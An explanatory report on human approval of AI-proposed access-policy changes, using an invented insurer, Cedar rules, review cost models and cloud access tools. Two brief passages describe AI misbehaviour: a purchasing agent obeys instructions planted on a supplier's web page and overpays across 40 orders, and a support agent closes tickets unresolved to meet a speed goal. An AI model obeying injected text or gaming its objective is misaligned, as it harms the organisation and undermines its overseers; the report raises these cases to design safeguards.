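# Human Approval in AI-Assisted Access Governance

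## What is an access policy, and where does AI come into governing it?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may use which data and systems. An organisation's access policy is the set of rules stating who may perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. Access governance is the wider job of keeping those rules right as staff, systems and laws change. It includes writing, approving and implementing the rules, then checking who has access to what.

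Much of access governance has been manual work. AI systems can now search access logs for gaps, propose changes, write the rules in a form that software enforces, and activate them. People used to do each of these steps, so an organisation has to decide which ones it still wants a person to approve.

### The parts of a rule

*How We Built Cedar* (2024), a paper on an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides a rule into four parts. The principal is whoever wants to act, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the conditions limit when the rule applies. The principal is usually an employee but can also be a program. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, say that a program always acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority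 to perform the operation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, also record the purpose of the access, which they consider crucial when the principal is an AI agent.

These parts can differ for each party using the same information. In an example from a draft guide by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, four parties use the same health insurance claim. The claims examiner needs billing and diagnostic codes and a little demographic data. The patient's doctor needs to check the diagnosis and referral but does not need the payment details. The patient wants to know the claim's status, and the employer needs only the number of claims. According to HHS, the US health department, insurers and other organisations under the health-privacy rule must identify in advance which people or classes of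 people need health information for their jobs, which categories they need, and on what conditions.

The simplest access rules list individuals by name. Hu and colleagues trace how these lists gave way to roles and then to attributes. Under a role-based rule, an administrator assigns people to a role, such as claims examiner, and the role carries the access. An attribute-based rule tests facts such as the person's department, the type of record or the time of day. Roles suit stable jobs, but when access depends on several facts at once, such as training and location, administrators end up creating more and more narrow roles, which practitioners call role explosion. Attribute-based rules avoid this, and they cover new staff without anyone editing them. For example, a hospital that lets all cardiology nurse practitioners view heart patients' records doesn't have to change the policy when it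 hires another one. However, whoever maintains the personnel data can widen or narrow access without changing the policy, so approval of the policy text does not cover every change in who has access.

Rules either permit or forbid. Here is a permit rule in Cedar for an invented health insurer, whose case runs through the later sections:

```
permit (
    principal in Team::"analysts",
    action == Action::"viewClaim",
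    resource is Claim
)
when { context.authentication.usedMFA };
```

An access policy might let any member of the analysts' team view any claim if they logged in with more than one proof of identity.

The engine checks each request against the relevant rules and combines the results in the order set out in Cedar's documentation. If any forbid rule matches, the engine returns Deny. If no forbid rule matches but at least one permit rule does, it returns Allow. If no rule matches, it returns Deny, which is known as deny by default. The insurer therefore doesn't need a rule barring marketing staff from claims, as long as no rule gives them access.

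Forbid rules act as guardrails that override permissions. In the documentation's worked example, Jane has permission to do anything with a certain holiday photo, but the photo is tagged "Private" and a forbid rule bars everyone except the owner from viewing private photos, so Jane is refused. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so that one faulty rule cannot lock everybody out. This includes forbid rules, so the protection a faulty one should provide is lost unless the application checks the error report.

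Cedar is a language for policy as code, the practice of writing access policy in a formal language that software can test and enforce. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is another. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, find three problems with writing the checks into each application instead: programmers easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, auditors have to read application code to learn who can do what, and changing a rule requires changing the software. When the rules are in a separate file, people can read them and compare versions, and tools can analyze them. In one of the paper's examples, the rules of a to-do-list application are rewritten in a way that looks equivalent. The analysis tool returns a counterexample, an intern who could see his own lists under the old rules but cannot under the new ones. An approver can judge a case like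 this far more easily than two blocks of code.

The usual standard for how much access to grant is least privilege, the principle that each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, applies this principle to software processes as well as to people.

### Changing a policy, deciding a request, reviewing access

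People use "approving access" to mean three activities. Changing a policy alters the rules, which affects every later request they cover. Deciding an access request means applying the existing rules to a single attempt by a person or program to use a resource. An access review is a periodic check in which a manager or owner confirms or removes access that people already hold.

Software such as Cedar's engine decides requests without a person, and always gives the same answer for the same request, data and rules. Some researchers are now trying language models where the written policy needs interpreting. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (2025) describes a controller that uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each request against an organisation's policies in six stages. The controller applies non-negotiable checks early and refuses any request where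 the requester's identity or the relevant policy is missing. The model has considerable discretion over requests but doesn't change any policy. A wrong answer affects one request, although a model with a consistent flaw would repeat the error.

Organisations review access because people stop needing some of the privileges they hold, and, as Hu and colleagues point out, privileges accumulate when nobody revokes the old ones. NIST therefore has organisations re-examine privileges at intervals they choose and remove those they can no longer justify. Part of this clean-up needs neither AI nor a fresh human decision. NIST's catalogue also provides for disabling accounts after a set period of inactivity. For temporary accounts, NIST prefers automatic removal to removal at the administrator's convenience because it considers automation more consistent.

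Approval at one of these points does not count as approval at the others. A manager who grants one investigator's request has not approved a rule for her whole team. A committee's approval of a rule two years ago does not prove that the people it covers still need access. Approval of a policy change matters most, because one decision then governs thousands of requests that nobody will review individually.

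### Who does what

The data owner is responsible for a set of data and, according to Hu and colleagues, has the authority to establish what others may do with it. At the insurer, this is the head of claims. A policy author, typically a security engineer, turns the owner's wishes into rules. The approver has the authority to accept or refuse a proposed policy or change, and may be the owner, a security manager or both. The requester is whoever wants to use the data. An auditor later checks whether the rules, and how people used them, match the organisation's commitments.

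In a small firm, one person may fill several of these roles, but separation of duties means that no person or program may both propose and approve the same sensitive change. NIST's catalogue has a similar rule that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

AI can fill more than one role too. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service in which the requester is an AI agent. The service intercepts the agent's calls to outside tools and checks each one against the policy before letting it through. The check runs outside the agent's own code, so manipulating the agent is less likely to bypass it. The service also logs its decisions for auditors to review. It uses AI as a policy author as well. When a developer describes a rule for the agent in plain English, the AI drafts candidate Cedar policies, and the service tests them for rules that are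 too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy.

### From insight to deployment

A policy change that involves AI passes through four steps: insight, suggestion, final policy definition and deployment approval. The hypothetical insurer has just set up a fraud team. The insurer's AI system compares team lists and access logs with the current rules.

Insight is the step in which AI reports facts about access. The insurer's system reports that the new fraud team lacks access to claims records, while the 40 members of the analysts' team have access to them but never use it. The system attaches the team lists, the current rule and the log entries as evidence, but does not change anyone's access.

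In the suggestion step, AI proposes a specific change or decision that has no effect until someone accepts it. Here, the system proposes replacing the analysts' name with the fraud team's in the Cedar rule above. Changing that one name would give the fraud team access and, because Cedar denies by default, shut out the 40 analysts unless another rule lets them in. The system passes the draft change and the reason for it to the next step.

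Final policy definition means deciding what the organisation wants the policy to allow and writing the exact rules that express it. The system's draft leaves open whether fraud investigators need every claim or only suspicious ones, and whether an analyst who never opens a claim still needs access. Suppose the head of claims decides that investigators may view only claims with a fraud flag and that the analysts should lose access. The rule then needs another condition, which a security engineer or the AI system can write.

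Hu and colleagues distinguish a natural-language policy, which people can understand but which may be ambiguous, from the digital policy that a machine enforces. Meaning can be lost when converting one into the other. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who built a system that translates English rules into Rego, describe how a language model can turn a rule about "the assigned nurse" into code that compiles but admits every nurse. At the insurer, the equivalent mistake would be to leave out the fraud flag. The rule would still run, but it would open every claim to the fraud team. Final policy definition should therefore produce both the exact rules and a plain statement of intent to test them against.

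Deployment approval is the decision to put a defined policy into force on live systems. Hu and colleagues want policies tested thoroughly before they are enforced, to make sure they meet the intended need. The insurer's approver, a security manager, sees the old and new rules, the test results and the names of those who would gain or lose access before she accepts or refuses the new rule. If she accepts, the rule goes live and starts to produce logs, which the system uses to draw its next insight.

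A product may combine these steps. If the insurer's system has a single "Apply" button, one click accepts the suggestion, finalizes the definition and puts it into force. The record then shows one approval for three decisions, and the person who clicked may have considered only one of them.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop must act before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches the system go ahead and can intervene. The difference matters when that person does nothing. If the insurer's security manager is in the loop and away on holiday, the fraud team waits. If she is on the loop, the change goes live and the analysts lose their access even if she hasn't read the notice.

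Some policy engines build the first arrangement into the decisions they return. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) adds to the usual Allow and Deny a third result, Approve, which suspends the action until someone with authority consents. The AWS service allows something similar through a second policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier events in a session and, for example, block a transfer unless an approval came first. Both let a person approve individual actions under a policy, but neither requires approval for changes to the policy itself unless the organisation treats editing it as an action that needs consent.

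In *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, Agarwal, Amini and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that would run a company's data systems from end to end. People would remain involved only to clarify goals, approve actions that change the state of a system, and receive results. The researchers are more cautious about governance than about most other parts of the work. Regulation is scattered across legal documents, and they judged that AI techniques still needed significant work to be helpful there. At the insurer, the head of claims would explain what the fraud team is for, and the security manager would approve the switch. AI agents would prepare the finding, the proposal and the Cedar text for them.

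## What decides whether a step needs a person's approval?

Most published designs for AI in governance keep people in charge of some part of the process, on the principle that AI should augment human decisions rather than replace them. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, states this principle for organisations that act on AI advice, and adds that governance decisions stay under the organisation's control. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, require that authorised people supervise, validate or be able to override every critical decision.

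Both versions of the principle leave open which of the four steps needs a person's approval. Kang and colleagues require only the power to override, so a person who watches and can intervene meets their requirement as well as one who must approve first. In Dixon's framework, a formula sets how much weight AI advice gets, and nobody needs to approve individual decisions.

### Arguments for keeping a person

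One reason to require a person's approval is legitimacy. The insurer has authorised its head of claims, not a program, to say who may use claims data. Dixon makes a related point about regulated industries, where organisations must justify the process behind a decision as well as the decision itself. But people with authority can delegate it. Cedar's engine decides thousands of requests without the head of claims, and its decisions are just as legitimate because the head of claims approved the rules. For a policy to be legitimate, a person must decide what it is for and how far software may go in changing it, but it isn't obvious that a person must also approve every change within those limits.

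People also know things that nobody has written down. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a specification gap. Nobody can write out an objective completely, and an AI agent pursues the written version. In their example, an agent is told to resolve support tickets quickly, so it closes them unresolved. At the insurer, the logs show that the 40 analysts never open claims, but not that they are due to help with claims after the next big storm. The analysts' manager knows this, but the security manager who approves deployment may know less about the analysts' work than the AI system does. Her approval would then add nothing on this point. This supports asking someone who knows the analysts' work, preferably before anyone writes the rule.

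Another reason to involve a person is that people affected by a decision should be able to contest it. Kang and colleagues complain that people cannot understand, challenge or correct what opaque AI systems do. An analyst who loses access needs to be told why and to reach someone who can restore it. Both can happen after the change, as long as the organisation records what changed and why. For this purpose, prior approval matters mainly when an appeal would come too late.

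Finally, someone has to be responsible for the outcome. Dixon draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. If the security manager signs 40 changes a day based on one-line summaries from the AI system, she has the formal authority and the system has most of the real authority. Her signature gives the organisation somebody to blame but isn't much of a check on the system. An organisation can also hold a manager responsible for a system's overall behaviour without having her approve every action, as it does when she runs a department, though legal duties may require more.

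So the arguments make a good case for human authority over access policy, and a patchier one for human approval of each change.

### The case against more approvals

People make inconsistent decisions. Dixon's review of the research on human decisions with AI reports that people may rely on algorithms too much, rely on them too little after seeing them err, or use the same recommendation differently depending on how it is presented. Two approvers, or one approver on different days, could therefore decide the same proposal differently. NIST prefers automatic removal of temporary accounts because of the same concern about inconsistency.

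Human approval also takes time, and the old policy stays in force while a proposal waits. If the proposal would close an account that a former employee can still use, that person keeps access until someone approves the change. Refusing to automate a step is therefore also a decision to keep the current rules for longer, which may not be the cautious choice.

Waiting for approval makes a step safer only if the approver reads the proposal. Kang and colleagues cite Kuziemski and Misuraca, who studied public-sector cases in Canada, Poland and Finland and observed that human oversight frequently fails in practice. Kang and colleagues respond by having software enforce the human check. Software can ensure that a person clicked "approve", but ensuring that she read the proposal is much harder. Approving without reading still takes time, and it may make everyone else less careful because they assume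 that she has checked.

Measurements of how often this happens appear later in this report. The objection is correct that an approval must be useful enough to justify the burden it adds. Whether it is depends partly on the step being approved.

### The four steps as stages of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem in cockpits and control rooms well before generative AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions. Information acquisition is gathering and filtering data, information analysis is combining the data into an assessment, decision selection is choosing what to do about it, and action implementation is carrying out the choice.

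Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A hospital might let software diagnose a patient but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Within a single function, such as selecting decisions, software may offer a person several options, go ahead unless the person vetoes it, or act without the person's input. In the terms used earlier, the person choosing among options is in the loop, and the person with a veto is on the loop.

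The four steps of a policy change correspond only roughly to these functions:

| Step | Closest function | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | Information acquisition and information analysis | One step covers two functions. Counting log entries is acquisition, while calling a permission unnecessary is analysis. |
| Suggestion | Decision selection, with a person free to refuse | A system that shows one option has already discarded the others. |
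| Final policy definition | Decision selection | The step also settles the goal, which the four functions take as given. |
| Deployment approval | The point between decision selection and action implementation | Approval is permission to act. Software does the implementing. |

Another mismatch is that a pilot's decision usually produces one action, while the insurer's decision to deploy a policy leads to thousands. For each request, the engine gathers facts, evaluates them, selects an answer and enforces it, so it performs all four functions again.

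Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work and doesn't just remove some of it. The insurer's security engineer used to write rules and would now read rules that a machine wrote. Reading rules is a different skill, and practising it may not maintain the engineer's ability to write them.

### What happens when the automation fails

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which Johnson (2025) still cites for the trade-off it found, combined 18 experiments on how people perform as automation takes over more of a task. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, and each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine took over later functions or more of the same function. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with measures of human performance,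 on a scale from −1 to 1.

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a correlation of 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to perform worse (−0.34) and to understand less of what the system was doing (−0.29). Reported workload fell somewhat with more automation, but the drop was not statistically significant. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

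For access policy, that boundary lies between insight and suggestion. This complicates any plan to let AI suggest changes and rely on an alert person to approve them. By the time the security manager sees a proposal, the system has already selected the action. The experiments give some reason to expect that she will understand the situation less well than if she had worked out a change from the facts, and withholding the "Apply" button would not undo this.

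The correlations are moderate, though, and fewer of the experiments measured breakdowns than routine work. In a breakdown, operators had to take the task back, whereas an approver has to notice a faulty access rule when nothing has visibly broken. The approver also usually has more time than a pilot. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis is a good reason to be wary of treating suggestions as harmless, but it can't show how much worse an approver of access rules will do.

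### Which changes need more care

Whether a step needs a person's approval depends on how much it affects as well as on the kind of step, since one suggestion may concern a single unused account and another every claim the insurer holds.

Widening access is usually riskier than narrowing it, because somebody may read or copy data before anyone notices the mistake. The security manager can restore the old rule in seconds, but she cannot take back data that an investigator has already read. An organisation deciding whether it can undo a change should therefore consider the effects as well as the setting.

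Narrowing access discloses nothing, but it can stop people from doing their jobs. Suppose a hospital removes any permission that its staff have not used for 90 days. A doctor who opens emergency records twice a year could be locked out during an emergency, and restoring her access the next morning would not help the patient. One overly broad condition in a forbid rule can shut out a whole department. Locking out administrators is worse still. If a new rule requires every administrator to use a security key and none of them has one yet, nobody can log in to reverse it.

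Public services have the same problem. Darapaneni and colleagues list exclusion by Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, among real-world failures of data governance, and record a Supreme Court ruling that a failed authentication must not lead to denial. An organisation that reviews only changes that widen access will miss such harms.

The number of people and records a rule covers also matters. Suppose the fraud team has 12 members and the insurer holds 200,000 claims, 3,000 of them flagged for fraud. The AI system's original draft would let every member open every claim, creating 2.4 million new pairings of person and claim. Limiting the rule to flagged claims reduces that number to 36,000. The two versions of the rule differ by only one line, and neither includes these totals.

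A limit on the size of each change can also miss the combined effect of many small ones. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order without approval. A supplier's web page contains text telling the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. It could spend as much as two million rupees without any order exceeding its limit. Similarly, an AI system that grants access to one person at a time could keep each change within its limit while granting access to many people.

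A machine can check some properties of a change better than a person can. For example, Cedar's analysis tool can look for requests that only the new version of a policy allows, and a test can confirm that the emergency and administrator accounts still work. If these checks pass, a person looking for the same faults by eye adds little. But the tools can't establish whether fraud investigators should see diagnoses at all.

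What investigators should see is a question of value, because the insurer must decide how much of its customers' privacy to give up to catch more fraud. Better figures on fraud would inform that choice but not settle it. A proposal that omits the fraud flag is wrong because the head of claims asked for the flag. But if nobody has yet decided what investigators should see, the proposal has no intention to match, and the system's past accuracy is irrelevant. The argument from legitimacy is strongest in this case, and the decision belongs to a person with authority over the data.

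### When a review pays for itself

When a change requires no new value judgement, an organisation can compare the expected loss with and without review. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change is wrong and *L* the average loss if a wrong one takes effect. Without review, the expected loss is *p·L*.

A review costs *c*. The reviewer catches a share *s* of the wrong proposals, which leaves an expected loss of *p·(1−s)·L*. She also refuses a share *f* of the good ones, and each mistaken refusal forfeits a benefit *B*, for an expected cost of *(1−p)·f·B*. Reviewing is cheaper if these three costs together come to less than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

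```
p·s·L  >  c + (1−p)·f·B
```

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs in time and mistaken refusals.

In an invented example, the AI system is wrong in 5% of its proposals, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Her time costs $60 per proposal, and she refuses 2% of the good proposals, losing $500 each time. The right side is 60 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 500, or $69.50.

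Wrongly opening claims to an entire team might cost $20,000. Reviewing that change prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $600, in expected losses, so the review is clearly worth its $69.50 cost. Wrongly removing a rarely used permission from a single account might cost only $200, in which case a review at the same cost prevents $6 in expected losses. An organisation that reviewed 100 such changes a month would lose about $6,350 a month.

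With these figures, a review breaks even when an error would cause a loss of about $2,300. The result also depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches errors and how often the AI system makes them. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 7% of errors, reviewing isn't worthwhile even for the $20,000 change. Reviewing that change also stops being worthwhile if the system improves until it is wrong less than about once in 170 proposals, even if the reviewer is as good as before. For the $200 change, the system would have to be wrong more than half the time for a review to be worthwhile.

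Darapaneni and colleagues apply a result from the economists Gordon and Loeb that gives a rough cross-check. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A $60 review is within that limit for the larger change, at 6% of the $1,000 expected loss, but well over it for the smaller one, at six times the $10 expected loss.

Different properties of a change affect different terms in the rule. Widening access, irreversible effects and a large number of records all tend to raise *L*, and a lockout can too. Machine checks lower *p* before a person sees the proposal, but they may also lower *s* because the remaining errors are hard to detect.

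### What the rule leaves out

The organisation has to know the figures. It can time its reviews, but it will rarely know how often its AI system is wrong, and it will learn about some losses years later or never. An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one wrong "small" change in a thousand exposed the whole claims database at a cost of $5 million, the average loss would rise from $200 to about $5,200, and reviewing the small changes would become worthwhile.

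The rule accounts for the reviewer's time but not the wait for her answer. When a proposal would close a security hole, leaving the hole open during the wait could cost more than the review. An insurer will also set *L* too low if it counts only its own fines and repairs, because patients suffer much of the harm when their records leak.

Reviews also affect one another. A security manager with five proposals to read can give each more attention than one with 200, so adding reviews of trivial changes may reduce her chance of catching a serious error. The rule also compares a review only with doing nothing, when a permission that expires after a week might prevent most of the loss for less than $60.

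Nor does the rule allow for errors that spread. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a model that does. They ask what share *a* of an agent's actions should go ahead without review, given a review cost of *c*, an expected harm of *h* from an unreviewed action and a factor *β* for how strongly errors carry over into other unreviewed actions:

```
cost per action  =  c·(1−a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)
```

If errors don't spread, *β* is zero and the answer is all or nothing: review everything when *h* exceeds *c*, and otherwise review nothing. This matches the simpler rule for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never refuses a good proposal. If errors do spread, the last few unreviewed actions are the most dangerous, and a mixture can be best. For *β* = 1.5, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is 78% when the harm is 0.3 of the review cost, and 8% when it is 0.8 of the review cost. (Darapaneni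 and colleagues describe the lower ratio as a third, for which their formula gives 67%.)

These numbers are illustrative, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. The model also assumes that review is perfect, which overstates the benefit of review. It is more useful for showing that an organisation should have a schedule with different levels of autonomy for different classes of action. Darapaneni and colleagues add two limits to this schedule. The law may require a person for some decisions regardless of cost, and the organisation cannot promise more reviews than its staff can carry out.

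### Adjusting authority as evidence comes in

Both calculations treat the AI system's quality as fixed. In practice, an organisation learns about that quality from experience, and some of that experience no longer applies when the supplier releases a new model. Dixon addresses this by treating delegation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions when the true state is hidden.

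In Dixon's set-up, the organisation acts on a weighted average of two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a reference process it has already validated. At each step, the software uses Bayes' rule and the AI's evidence to update its probability estimates for the hidden conditions. It then calculates a risk score, which rises when the estimates are uncertain, when they have shifted sharply and when a mistake would have serious consequences. It chooses the weight for the AI's recommendation by balancing the expected gain against that risk, the distance from the reference recommendation and the cost of intervening. The AI's stated confidence cannot raise this weight by itself.

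Dixon tested this policy in simulated financial markets against five simpler ones, such as a fixed weight or a threshold on the AI's stated confidence, and ran 100 simulations at each of four levels of AI quality. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference process did slightly better.

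The scores favor the adaptive policy because they measure the balance of gain and risk that Dixon designed it to pursue. The investment results are more mixed. In a separate set of 500 simulations with an AI that failed partway, following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year, while the adaptive policy gained 5.6%. Ignoring the AI gained 5.3%, so most of the benefit came from not trusting a failing system. Dixon also replayed historical market data with altered AI outputs, using the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility, to measure performance. Governance raised the ratio from 0.83 to 0.99 when the AI was unreliable, but cut it from 1.56 to 0.39 when the AI was reliable. Caution can therefore reduce performance with a good system far more than it improves performance with a bad one, and that loss is a large-scale example of the *f·B* term in the decision rule.

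Dixon's experiments had no human approvers, and access policy differs from investment in two important ways. An investor can follow 54% of a recommendation, but an analyst either has permission to open a claim or doesn't. Investors also learn quickly whether a decision made money, whereas an excessive permission can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. A long run without reported errors is therefore weaker evidence of quality in access governance than in trading.

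The general idea still applies if the insurer adjusts which changes need approval instead of blending answers. It could start by reviewing every proposal to remove an unused permission. If its approvers find few errors, and later spot checks confirm this, it could let the system make such changes alone. It would resume the reviews after a new model was introduced or a serious mistake occurred. Without the spot checks, the insurer couldn't tell whether approvers found few errors because the system was good or because they were lax.

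### Writing thresholds into a charter

If an organisation leaves these judgments to individual approvers, each will apply a different threshold. Darapaneni and colleagues provide a template for a governance charter that fixes the thresholds in advance. Under its clause on risk appetite, a governance council sets how much autonomy AI may have for each class of task, the value above which an action needs human review, and the kinds of irreversible action that always need it. The council also sets the conditions under which a system stops automatically. Another clause requires every action to pass through a checkpoint that returns "allow", "review" or "deny" and records the answer even if the action never happens.

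The template leaves the numbers blank. A limit in rupees or dollars makes sense for purchases, but an access change has no price, so the insurer would have to base its limits on the number of people and records affected. Its charter might require approval for any change that lets a new team open claims or removes access from more than ten people. To address the problem of the 40 orders, it would also need a monthly limit on the combined effect of the system's changes. Changes to emergency and administrator access would need approval at any size, because a mistake could remove the access people need to correct it.

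The accompanying risk assessment includes questions about where the organisation has placed human review and whether the cost model supports that choice. To answer them, someone must at least write down an estimate that others can dispute. Under the charter, the council also treats a refusal rate of zero as a problem to investigate. If reviewers never refuse anything, the system may be making no mistakes, or the reviewers may be approving everything without checking.

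The template requires an annual review of the charter and a record of every change to the thresholds. At the insurer, changing a threshold should also need the council's approval. Otherwise the AI system could propose raising the limit on unreviewed changes, and the security manager could accept with the same click she uses for an unused account.

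## What may AI report and recommend on its own?

Reporting and recommending seem to be the safest steps to give to AI, since neither changes anyone's access. Cloud providers already automate both, and their manuals describe how the software reaches a finding and at what point a person must act.

### Comparing access held with access used

Most of these tools list the permissions an account holds and report those that don't appear in the logs as excess. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes how the company's identity and access management (IAM) recommender does this using the last 90 days of activity, or less if the account has held the role for a shorter time.

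Google also has to define what counts as using a permission. An employee who edits a virtual machine in the web console also uses the permission to view its settings, because the console displays them. If a program only tests whether it has certain permissions, Google counts all of them as used.

The recommender uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account will still need. Google trains the model on its customers' anonymised activity. If people who use permissions A and B usually use C as well, the model predicts that someone who has used only A and B will probably need C. The model also considers which permissions Google's ready-made roles bundle together and how similar the permissions are in meaning. The recommender then proposes removing the account's role or replacing it with one with fewer permissions. In an example from Google Cloud, a senior manager holds the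 powerful Owner role but only looks at reports, so the recommender proposes a role for viewing data.

AWS's Access Analyzer can also draft access policies. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, it reads up to 90 days of an account's activity logs and produces a policy template with the actions it finds there. A person then fills in the specific resources, adds or removes permissions, and attaches the finished policy.

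AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes two other functions of the same product. One detects unused roles, passwords, keys and permissions. The other uses the policies to determine who could reach a given resource, whether or not they ever have. Because this second kind of finding follows logically from the policies, an approver can rely on it more than on a finding of excess access, which always involves a guess about the future.

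### Peers, past patterns and sensitive data

Other tools compare people with one another. Microsoft's access reviews can measure how far each member of a group is from the others in the company's reporting structure, and recommend removing anyone who is distant from all the rest. At the insurer, this might pick out a marketing employee whom someone added to the analysts' group and forgot to remove. It might also pick out the one lawyer who does belong in the fraud team's group, because she reports to a different director. But it would miss a whole team with too much access, such as the 40 analysts who never open claims, because none of them differs from the other 39.

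Role mining derives new rules from past activity. Google Cloud's recommender does this in a limited way. When no existing role fits a common pattern of use, it may propose a custom role containing only the permissions used, which the customer then has to maintain. It proposes at most 15 new custom roles a day across an organisation, and none once the organisation has 100. Attribute rule mining does the same with facts about people. If everyone who opened flagged claims last quarter had the job title "investigator", the software would propose that title as a condition.

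Rules mined this way reproduce what people did under the old rules. The insurer's fraud team has never had access to claims, so its activity doesn't show that it needs any. The insurer's AI system found that gap by comparing team lists with the rules. Google's recommender wouldn't propose the missing access, because it suggests adding access only for accounts that Google's own services use.

AI can also look for sensitive data that needs protection. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* describes an add-on that uses Presidio, a privacy analysis engine, to find personal details in text on its way to an AI model. A simpler add-on finds access keys and similar secrets by matching fixed patterns. In both, a single setting determines whether the software reports what it finds and leaves the text unchanged ("detect" mode) or replaces what it finds ("redact" mode). In redact mode, the software acts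 on its own classification, so if it mistakes a drug's name for a surname, the AI model receives the text without the drug's name.

### Where the software stops

The tools from the three providers differ in what they may change without a person:

| Tool | What it reports | What it proposes | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's IAM recommender | Permissions unused for up to 90 days; programs that can act as other programs | Removing a role or replacing it with a smaller one | Nothing by itself, but customers can automate the change |
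| AWS's Access Analyzer | Who can reach a resource; unused roles, passwords, keys and permissions | A draft policy or a narrower replacement | Nothing until a person attaches the policy or deletes the item |
| Microsoft's access reviews | Last sign-in; distance from the rest of the group | Approving or denying each person's access | Access itself, if an administrator has chosen automatic application |
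| Microsoft's Access Review Agent | Several facts about each person, with a written summary | Approving or denying each person's access | Nothing until the reviewer submits a decision |

The Access Review Agent is the only one of these that the approver can chat with. Microsoft presented it as a way to help reviewers who face long lists with little context and approve everything. The agent checked whether the person had signed in, still worked for the organisation, had recently changed jobs and resembled others with the same access. It also took into account earlier decisions about that person. A fixed scoring method turned these facts into a recommendation, and a language model explained it and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat. The final decision went through under the reviewer's own identity.

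This division of labour prevents the language model from inventing a recommendation and ensures that the same facts always produce the same score. The explanation could still make a weak recommendation sound well founded. Using earlier decisions is also risky because if a reviewer approved everyone last year without checking, those approvals become evidence this year.

Microsoft announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 and would not release the agent generally, citing customer feedback. Microsoft's notice doesn't describe the feedback, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the recommendations were good. The agent also handled reviews of at most 35 decisions, so the insurer's team of 40 analysts would have been too large for it.

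### Why "unused" doesn't mean "unneeded"

Like the doctor who opens emergency records twice a year, an accountant at the insurer may need a permission only one day a year, to close the books. With a 90-day window, that permission appears unused on about 275 days of the year, so a finding that it is unused can be accurate and still mislead the reader.

Google's prediction of future needs should prevent some of these mistakes, but it is probably weakest for rare tasks, such as emergency work. To protect privacy, Google Cloud trains the general model only on patterns of use that appear often enough across its customers. Google can adapt the model to a particular organisation, which may help if that organisation has had the emergency before. Customers can shorten the minimum observation period for some recommendations from 90 days to 30 to get them sooner, but Google warns that they may be less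 accurate.

Microsoft's simplest rule uses an even shorter window. It recommends denying access to anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days, which would include an employee on long sick leave.

The opposite mistake is to treat use as proof of need. If an analyst reads her neighbours' claims out of curiosity, the software counts that as use, which favours keeping her permission. Google Cloud promises never to recommend a role that leaves out a permission the account has used in the last 90 days. This sensibly avoids disrupting people's work, but it also preserves permissions that are being misused. AWS warns that its policy generation looks at all logged events, including actions that the system refused. The draft policy could therefore include a permission that the account never had, and a person who trusts the draft would grant more access while trying to reduce it.

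The logs are also incomplete. AWS's policy generation cannot identify individual actions on data, such as those in its S3 storage service. If the insurer stores claims there as files, the draft would omit the action an analyst uses to open one, and a person would have to add it. Google's recommender considers only Google's main access system. A customer that also grants access through separate lists attached to files has to work out how the two interact.

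### What the approver never sees

An approver can question only the findings that the software makes, so the tool's settings and limits affect the outcome before she sees anything.

When an administrator sets up AWS's check for outside access, she chooses a "zone of trust", either one account or the whole organisation. The software treats all sharing inside the zone as safe and doesn't report it. If the insurer chooses the whole organisation and someone then opens the claims files to the marketing department's account, the check produces no finding. The outside check is free, but AWS charges for a separate internal access check for each resource monitored. An organisation that uses only the free check will have a short list of findings, which its approver may take as a good sign.

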